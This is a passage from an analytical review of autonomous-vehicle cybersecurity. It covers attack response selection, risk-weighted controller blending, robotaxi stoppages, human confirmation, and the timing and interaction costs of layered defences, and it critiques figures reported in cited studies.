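5. After the response, it asks the detector whether the attack has stopped. If not, it cuts the response's benefit scores, mostly to a tenth, and chooses again.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the slowest of three selection methods took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response. A car at 70 km/h travels 0.6 metres in that time. In one test, an altered camera image affected the acceleration control, and the recommended method chose safe mode. The impact score rose from 200 for a stationary car to 300 at 100 km/h, but the method still chose safe mode. A response that suits a parked car may not suit one on a motorway, so speed seems to have too little influence on the choice.

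Experts assign the initial scores, which largely determine the result. REACT also assumes the detector is reliable and has no separate protection against false alarms, so a mistaken report about the camera could put a healthy car into safe mode. The prototype selects responses, but the researchers had not yet built the software to carry them out on each ECU.

### Blending control as the risk rises

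A sudden switch between controllers can itself unsettle a car. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore proposed mixing the two controllers' commands. RAIL, a framework published in January 2026, makes the mixture depend on signs of an attack. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a risk score from three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

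- r₁ measures how far the car's actual path differs from the planned one.
- r₂ rises as the time to a possible collision shrinks.
- r₃ measures how unusual the LiDAR data looks.

The score is

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃).

If the signals are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, R is 0.41. Above a threshold of 0.3, RAIL chooses a "shield", such as a speed cap or extra braking, and applies

u = (1 − α)a + αs,

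where a is the driving model's command, s is the shield's command and α grows from 0 to 1 with the risk. A human can override the result at any time, and RAIL learns mainly from risky moments and human takeovers. The weights make it less sensitive to a single clear warning than the design intends. Even at its maximum, r₁ or r₃ alone brings the score only to 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold.

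The researchers tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads and traffic. In one attack, false commands shifted the steering or acceleration by up to half its full range for five seconds in every thirty. In the other, on the same schedule, a false obstacle appeared in the LiDAR data 4 metres ahead of the vehicle. They compared RAIL with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and with HACO and HAIM, which also learn from human interventions.

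| Attack and method | Reached the goal safely | Human took over | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False commands: PPO | 23% | 85% | 62% |
| False commands: HACO | 58% | 90% | 75% |
| False commands: HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands: RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False obstacle: PPO | 49% | 21% | 23% |
| False obstacle: HACO | 74% | 24% | 29% |
| False obstacle: HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
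| False obstacle: RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

RAIL did best on every measure, and the drop in human takeovers is the most useful result. But the figures don't fit the paper's own definitions. A successful run is one that reaches its goal without a crash, so the success and crash rates shouldn't total more than 100 per cent, yet HACO's total 133 per cent under false commands. The two columns must be based on different runs or different definitions of success, so the size of RAIL's advantage is uncertain.

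The false commands also entered before the safety layer, which could still correct them, whereas an attacker who controlled the brake ECU would act after that layer. Without attacks, RAIL barely differed from HAIM. Both had an 85 per cent success rate, and RAIL had 0.75 safety violations per run against HAIM's 0.76. In a second simulator, CARLA, RAIL reached the goal more often than HAIM (41 against 38 per cent) but had more violations (12.38 against 11.25).

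Blending also makes safety hard to prove, because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the driving model steers left around an obstacle and the shield steers right, the average command sends the car straight into it. Most of RAIL's shields only moderate the model's command, so this conflict should be rare, but a car close to an obstacle is safer following one safe plan completely.

### When stopping is the problem

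Most of these designs stop the car as a last resort, but how safe that is depends on where it stops. A car that brakes hard in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Driving 500 metres to an exit at 50 km/h avoids that risk but takes 36 seconds, during which the car must rely on steering and perception that the attacker may have compromised. A designer might therefore have the car stop immediately if the main computer is suspect, but drive to an exit if the alarm concerns only one camera.

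Even pulling over can do harm. In October 2023, in an accident that did not involve an attack, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would remain stopped after certain collisions.

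Stopping can also be what an attacker wants. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise robotaxi services by immobilising the cars without hacking them. They placed traffic cones on the bonnets, and the cars detected an obstruction, stopped, and stayed there until someone removed the cone. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would notify the police.

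People can use the same caution to trap a passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports another case of deliberate interference, in which vandalism left a Waymo passenger helpless and in danger. A driver might have gotten away, but if a car never moves while people surround it, those people decide when the trip continues.

The larger stoppages happened without an attack. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for a reply. Waymo suspended the service, then updated the software to give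 the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, and that Waymo blamed congestion. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. A vehicle that waits in the road therefore has to keep enough energy to drive away.

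Floods caused the next stoppage, on 18 November. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but one car still blocked a flooded junction, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. It acted earlier for the next storms, pausing all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

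Sometimes the cars failed to stop when they should have. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that one car had tried to pass a rolling police roadblock, that California had banned the company's cars from its freeways, and that the remedy was a software update. This wasn't an attack either, but it shows why the choice is difficult. A car that stops for anyone who waves it down is easy to trap, but a more selective one may drive through a police roadblock.

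### Automatic response or human confirmation

An attack on the brakes leaves no time to ask a person. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.4 metres in the 30 milliseconds REACT takes to choose a response, and 1.4 metres in the 100 milliseconds the rover needed to begin a stop. If a remote assistant needs five seconds to look at the video and answer, the car travels 69 metres in that time. The manufacturer's security centre is slower still, and Hamad and colleagues cite a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that the response to a serious attack could take days or even weeks.

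Remote assistants are more useful once the car has slowed or stopped. They can work out that a cone on the bonnet is a prank, suggest a way round an obstruction, talk to the passengers and call the police. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, operators can also change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. The car's software regains control only after the operator confirms the problem is solved.

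A sensible design lets the car enter a safer state automatically but requires a person's approval to leave that state after a suspected attack. This prevents an attacker from restarting the car just by silencing the alarm.

The power cut showed that cars can wait a long time under this arrangement when many ask for help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help together, each request takes 30 seconds and 50 assistants are on duty. The last car waits 1,000 × 30 / 50 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. An attacker who could trigger the same alarm across a fleet would cause the same delay without tampering with any car's brakes. Operators can limit the disruption by first helping cars that block a junction or an ambulance, and by answering identical requests as a group. Group answers are risky after an attack, because one wrong approval would restart many compromised cars.

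An assistant also depends on the car's cameras and mobile connection. If the attacker controls either, the assistant may see a false image of a clear road, or no image at all. The vehicle therefore needs a plan for when it can't get a trustworthy answer, such as driving slowly to the kerb under its simple controller and waiting for someone to inspect it in person.

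## Do the layers strengthen one another, and what do they cost?

Researchers usually test one defence at a time, but a vehicle has to run several together. These defences share the vehicle's wiring, its computers and the short time before it must brake. A second layer can catch attacks that the first one misses, but it can also hide data the first one needs, slow it down or set off false alarms. Very few experiments have measured the combined effect.

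### Detection and recovery on a small car

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) combined attack detection, file checks and backup software in one design. They tried parts of it on a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle with ordinary cameras, a depth camera and a LiDAR.

In the first test, they blinded the depth camera with a laser while the car drove, and trained seven standard classifiers to recognise the attack. They split 88,976 samples, about half of them attacks, into five equal parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The best classifier, a random forest, classified 83.8 per cent of samples correctly and caught 89.4 per cent of attacks. Its precision was 80.1 per cent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of normal samples.

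A separate test to find the best alarm threshold used the same type of classifier and gave a much better result. The classifier reportedly missed none of the 13,902 attack samples and raised false alarms on 155 of the 3,893 normal samples, a false positive rate of 3.98 per cent. The 17,795 samples make up a fifth of the dataset, as expected for one fold, but a balanced fold would have contained about 9,000 normal samples. The unusual mix can't explain the better result, since each error rate is calculated within one class. The cross-validation figures are the safer guide because they cover the whole dataset.

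In the second test, the researchers tampered with the car's software. The car's main computer regularly calculated a hash of the files that control its object detector and compared it with a trusted value. If the two differed, the car switched to a verified backup module and restored the original files without stopping. The researchers altered the files five times under each condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, with a check every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The car detected every change. Hashes are designed to reveal such changes, so the result mainly shows that the software worked.

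In one recorded run, the car detected the tampering within 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002. In a driving demonstration at about 0.33 metres per second, it still stopped at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. At that speed, a car travels about a centimetre in the 0.032 seconds that detection and restoration took.

A detection delay of 0.030 seconds can't be typical if the checks are at least a second apart, because a change made just after one check goes unnoticed until the next. At 50 km/h, a car could travel up to 14 metres before the change is detected with checks every second, or 69 metres with checks every five seconds. If the tampering came at a random moment, the average would be half that. The method also misses an attacker who alters the model in the computer's memory but not the stored files.

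Tsai and colleagues tested the two defences in separate set-ups, and their results for the blinded camera cover only detection. The tests therefore provide some support for each defence, but do not show whether they work better together.

### Encryption, detection and privacy

Encryption can stop an intrusion detector from working. Material for SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course, explains that a detector can't analyse traffic inside an encrypted connection. In a car, the effect depends on what the detector uses. Detectors that Koltai and colleagues call flow-based use patterns such as message timing, so they still work on encrypted messages, but payload-based detectors don't because they need to read the content.

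A designer could give the detector the keys, but an intruder who took over the detector could then read everything. Each ECU could instead check the messages it has decrypted, but it would see only part of the traffic and could compare fewer sensors. SecOC avoids the conflict because it authenticates messages without encrypting them.

However, Serag and colleagues cite research that recovered a driver's location, driving habits and trip details from readable CAN messages. Encryption would not hide everything, because the identifier at the start of each message stays visible.

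Some detection methods are also useful to attackers. Researchers first published clock-based ECU identification as a defence, but an intruder can use it to find out which ECU sends which messages. Of 50 papers on attacks in the review by Serag and colleagues, 17 deal with confidentiality. Adding defence papers whose methods an attacker could reuse raises that number to 33.

The privacy problem grows when a manufacturer collects recordings from its whole fleet to investigate alarms. A bus that carries 2,000 messages a second, with 8 bytes of data each, produces about 58 megabytes an hour. If the car sends only the ten seconds around an alarm, the manufacturer receives 160 kilobytes, which reveals much less about where the driver went. But ten seconds may be too short to detect a slow attack, such as one that gradually shifts the car's position. The recordings also need protection. At Subaru,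 a weakness in an employee website exposed a year of customers' location history.

### Genuine messages that fail the check

Authentication is deliberately strict, so changing a single bit makes a message fail the check. On a CAN bus, ordinary noise rarely causes such failures, because the checksum catches most damaged messages first and the sender repeats them. Lost messages cause more trouble. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) describes the problem when data and its authentication tag travel in separate messages. If one is lost, the receiver may pair the data with the wrong tag. The check then fails, and the application may treat an ordinary loss as an attack. AUTOSAR therefore requires the software to match each tag with the right data.

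Restarts can have a similar effect. SecOC's protection against replay depends on a counter, but according to *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026), AUTOSAR leaves each manufacturer to decide how to preserve the counter through a reboot. If an ECU loses its counter, other ECUs may reject its genuine messages. This could undermine defences that restart a computer to remove malware. Bulusu describes one, called YOLO, that resets controllers as often as every 100 milliseconds and relies on the machine's inertia to keep it stable during the resets.

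AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* also lets software override the result of a check, making the ECU reject all messages of a certain type during an attack or accept messages that failed the check. Accepting them could keep a function working after a key is lost, but an attacker who gained control of the override could switch off authentication.

The problem is worse on radio links, which lose more messages, if designers save space by using one tag for several messages. Wagner, Serror and colleagues (2023), in *When and How to Aggregate Message Authentication Codes on Lossy Channels?*, simulated this for small wireless devices, not vehicles. In the simplest scheme, one tag covers n messages, and the receiver can check it only if all n arrive. If each is lost with probability q, the share of messages that the receiver can authenticate is

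(1 − q)ⁿ.

With 10 per cent loss, the chance that every message covered by a tag arrives is 90 per cent when the tag covers one message, but only 43 per cent when it covers eight. In one set of simulations, separate tags worked best when losses were high, and shared tags worked best when losses were low.

A wrongly rejected message matters more in a car than on an office network, where someone can usually reload a page. Cena and colleagues warn that false alarms in authentication can interrupt communication long enough to stop a control loop from working properly. They add that if an ECU broadcasts a warning whenever it detects an impostor, an attacker can use those warnings to disrupt the network.

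### New parts and frequent patches

Redundancy adds sensors, and remote monitoring adds a data connection. *In-vehicle network intrusion detection systems* (2023) attributes new entry points to the growing connectivity and complexity of vehicles. If a car has k entry points and an attacker has an independent chance p of getting through each one in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in is

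1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1 per cent, going from ten entry points to twelve raises this chance from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. The formula treats all entry points alike, but what an attacker can reach from each one matters more than how many there are. A new LiDAR that can only send data to one computer adds less risk than one that shares a network with the brakes and accepts updates from its supplier.

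A defence can also fail because it depends on another system. *Functionality is Short-lived without Security* (Adu-Kyere, 2026) studies such dependency chains in vehicles. Suppose a car uses the time from navigation satellites to check whether a V2X certificate is still valid. An attacker who spoofs the time could make the car reject genuine messages without breaking any cryptography. An independent clock would prevent this until it drifted too far.

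Patches create a conflict between security and safety because each one fixes a vulnerability but changes software that engineers have already tested. Bulusu notes that updates to vehicles in use complicate verification, and that even a different sampling frequency can make a stable controller unstable. A patch that adds a security check to a control loop might also destabilize the controller by slowing the loop down.

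If a full round of safety tests takes six weeks and somebody finds a new flaw every month, the manufacturer can't finish testing one patch before it needs the next. It could test several patches together, but this leaves some flaws unpatched for longer. Keeping rules that change often, such as a firewall's list of permitted connections, separate from the braking software helps because the manufacturer then has to show only that a new rule can't affect the brakes, which is much quicker than testing everything again. There are few published figures on how much repeated testing costs or how long it delays patches.

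### A time budget at 30 metres per second

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres every 100 milliseconds. The table estimates how far it travels between an obstacle appearing and the brakes responding. The times for the four computing stages come from *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), which measured them on a full-size vehicle running the open-source software Autoware. The actuator time comes from *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), which estimated it for the steering of a remotely driven vehicle, and brakes may respond faster.

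| Stage | Average time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| One LiDAR scan, at ten a second | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 ms | 2.7 m |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 0.9 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 8.4 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 3.6 m |
| Moving the actuators | 270 ms | 8.1 m |
| Total | 892 ms | about 27 m |

Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the car needs about 102 metres to stop.

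These figures are averages. The four computing stages took 522 milliseconds on average, but in the slowest 1 per cent of cases they took more than 1,037. That adds over 15 metres to the stopping distance, so an occasional slow cycle can add more distance than any of the security checks in the next table. The first three figures in that table are calculated from measurements of different systems, so they are only rough estimates.

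| Defence | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that checks CAN messages | 2.3–5.9 ms | 7–18 cm |
| Restoring a flooded LiDAR scan | 31 ms | 0.9 m |
| Checking other cars' perception data | 92 ms | 2.8 m |
| Classifying a sign with parts of it masked | 4–155 ms | 0.1–4.7 m |

Checks in the brake controller itself can be much faster. *CyFence* (2025) used a protected part of the processor to check whether an anti-lock braking controller's commands stayed within sensible limits. The check took 502 microseconds when the processor calculated the limits each time, and 27 microseconds when it looked them up in a stored table. The controller repeats its loop every 5 milliseconds, so the slower version uses 10 per cent of the available time and the faster one about 0.5 per cent.

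Cryptography can also add little delay if most of the work happens in advance. In a test with 660 simulated in-car applications, *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) measured an average of 1.7 milliseconds of cryptographic work each time an application subscribed to a data service. This work delays the start of the service, but not each later message. Some subscriptions took much longer because many applications made requests at once.

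If a car ran all four defences in the second table one after another, they would add a delay of about 284 milliseconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 8.5 metres. To stop in the original 102 metres, the car would have to drive at about 103 km/h instead. That seems a reasonable reduction in speed for protection against serious attacks, but it assumes that the driving software still works well with the extra delay.

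Tests suggest that the delay added by security checks could impair driving. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delays to several versions of a driving model. They completed at least 91 per cent of their routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but no more than 8.35 per cent at 200 milliseconds. *SWIFT* (2026) found a more gradual decline in another model, whose driving score in simulation fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with one second. How much delay a car can tolerate therefore depends heavily on its software, and designers need to measure it before they add a check.

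Some newer driving models leave no time for extra checks. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed six models on a parked vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds from the newest camera image to the finished plan. One model missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds, and two others missed it on all or nearly all of their plans.

The Autoware vehicle reacts about as quickly as a typical human driver, but the added checks would make it slower. It needs about 622 milliseconds for the LiDAR scan and the computing, while *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) cites typical reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds at the wheel. Another 284 milliseconds of checks would bring the vehicle's total to about 906. Faster software could make up for this, as a student racing team's system needed only 277 milliseconds in total.

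He and Shi found that Autoware spent 369 of its 522 milliseconds passing data between programs. They developed a faster method that uses shared memory, and estimated that it would save 232 milliseconds if every stage used it. That would offset most of the delay from the security checks above. But the method's only protection against altered data is an optional checksum, which wouldn't stop an attacker because it has no secret key. They suggest switching the checksum off in normal operation to save computing time.

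Designers can also run a check alongside the driving software, so that it doesn't delay the brakes. The car then acts on any false command until the check finishes. It would travel 2.8 metres during a 92-millisecond check, which is acceptable for a gentle steering correction but less so for a sudden swerve. These checks also compete with the driving software for the same processors. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that merely recording all of a driving system's data can interfere with its timing. The security monitor and the driving software should therefore each have a share of computing time that the other can't take.

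### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can find out what each layer contributes by removing it and repeating the attack, but few have done this for vehicles. Tests that attack several layers at once are even rarer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Its tests on small cars used no defences, because defences would have made it harder to isolate each attack's effect, and the heavier ones needed more computing power than the cars had.

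*SafeCoop* (2025) is a partial exception. It concerns cars that cooperate by exchanging messages in ordinary language, and it adds three defences one after another. The first is a firewall that filters suspicious messages, the second checks messages against the car's own sensor data, and the third compares messages from several senders. The table shows results for two kinds of attack, one that interferes with or replays messages and one that combines false content with forged senders.

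| Defences | Driving score, replay attack | Detection F1, replay attack | Driving score, forgery attack | Detection F1, forgery attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | 41.0 | 14.7% | 49.3 | 55.2% |
| Firewall and sensor check | 45.2 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 62.1% |
| All three | 46.3 | 33.4% | 52.6 | 67.3% |

Each layer helped, but detection improved much more than driving did. Under the forgery attack, the measure of collisions with other vehicles even rose, from 0.43 with the firewall to 0.65 with all three defences, so better detection does not guarantee safer driving. The table covers only three of the eight possible combinations of layers, counting no layers as one, and does not show how well the third defence would work without the second.

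Even a complete set of such tests can be misleading, because each layer changes what reaches the next. Suppose a million normal messages and 1,000 forged ones arrive, and authentication removes 990 of the forgeries. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of normal messages would then raise 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Without authentication, it would raise 900 correct alarms and the same 100 false ones. The detector therefore looks far worse with authentication, even though it cuts the number of successful forgeries from ten to one. In practice it would probably catch fewer than nine of those ten, since forgeries with valid tags are likely to come from a compromised ECU and to look more normal.

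*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines this problem in defences for AI models that use software tools. It reviewed 19 layered defences and found none for which researchers had reported what share of the inputs reaching each layer were attacks. A layer's measured contribution also depends on how researchers switch it off. They can let its inputs through, block them or send them to a backup, and in one system such choices changed the result 56-fold. The paper recommends two more runs for each layer, one with the layer always reporting an attack and one with it never reporting any.

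In a vehicle, a run with a detector that never raises an alarm would show how much the other layers can stop without it, and a run with one that always does would show whether false alarms can disable the car. Two such runs for each of six layers make 12 per attack, compared with 64 for every combination of layers switched on or off. The 12 runs would miss some problems that appear only when two layers fail together, so designers would still have to test the most dangerous pairs.

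### One design or separate layers?

Limited computing time is the strongest reason to design the layers together. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) explains that security is often hard to add after engineers have assigned tasks to ECUs and fixed the schedule, because little spare time is left. If they fix the security measures first, there may be no workable schedule. For example, if a brake controller already uses 4.7 of its 5 milliseconds, the 27-microsecond check from *CyFence* fits but the 502-microsecond version doesn't. An engineer who knows this early can choose the stored table or a faster chip.

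Safety and security teams also make different assumptions. Bulusu observes that control engineers usually assume delays and noise are limited, while security researchers assume an adversary may violate any assumption. Many failures come from such mismatched assumptions. For example, a controller proven stable at one sampling rate may become unstable when an overloaded computer slows it down. *Building a Cybersecurity Risk Metamodel for Improved Method and Tool Integration* (2024) finds that safety and security use similar models of risk despite their different cultures, and that tracing how an attack triggers an unsafe action is one way to connect them.

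A joint analysis can also quantify the connection between safety and security. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) uses copulas, mathematical functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. Such a model needs good data on how often attacks and failures occur together, but few attacks on self-driving vehicles are on record, so its results would depend heavily on expert estimates.

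The case for separate layers is that engineers can verify a small, simple component much more thoroughly than a large system. If six layers can all affect one another, engineers have to check 15 pairwise interactions, and recheck five of them whenever one layer changes. An integrated design can also create a new single point of failure. In the design by Tsai and colleagues, a "cross-layer coordinator" receives the alarms and decides when to switch to a backup, and they acknowledge that errors in it could spread through the whole vehicle. They also propose regularly changing the software, communication channels and settings to confuse attackers. These changes could make an intrusion detector trained on the old traffic less accurate, and every new configuration would need safety testing.

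Separate verification also has limits. Bulusu points out that the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple controller in reserve, does not address false sensor data or timing faults. Mathematical proofs are also limited, because they apply to a model that may leave out important physical effects or differ from the installed software.

It is probably better to plan the layers together but keep them as independent as possible while the car is driving. During design, the teams would agree on how much time each check may take, who holds which keys and which alarms may restrict which functions. The simple controller could still stop the car if the detector crashed or the coordinator sent false instructions.

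A coordinator could then have the power to make the car more cautious, for example by lowering its speed, but not to disable the brakes or cancel a stop. An attacker who took over the coordinator could still immobilise the car, and perhaps a whole fleet if every car used the same software. Preventing that would require a second, independent check before a car obeyed an outside command to stop, which would also delay genuine emergency stops.
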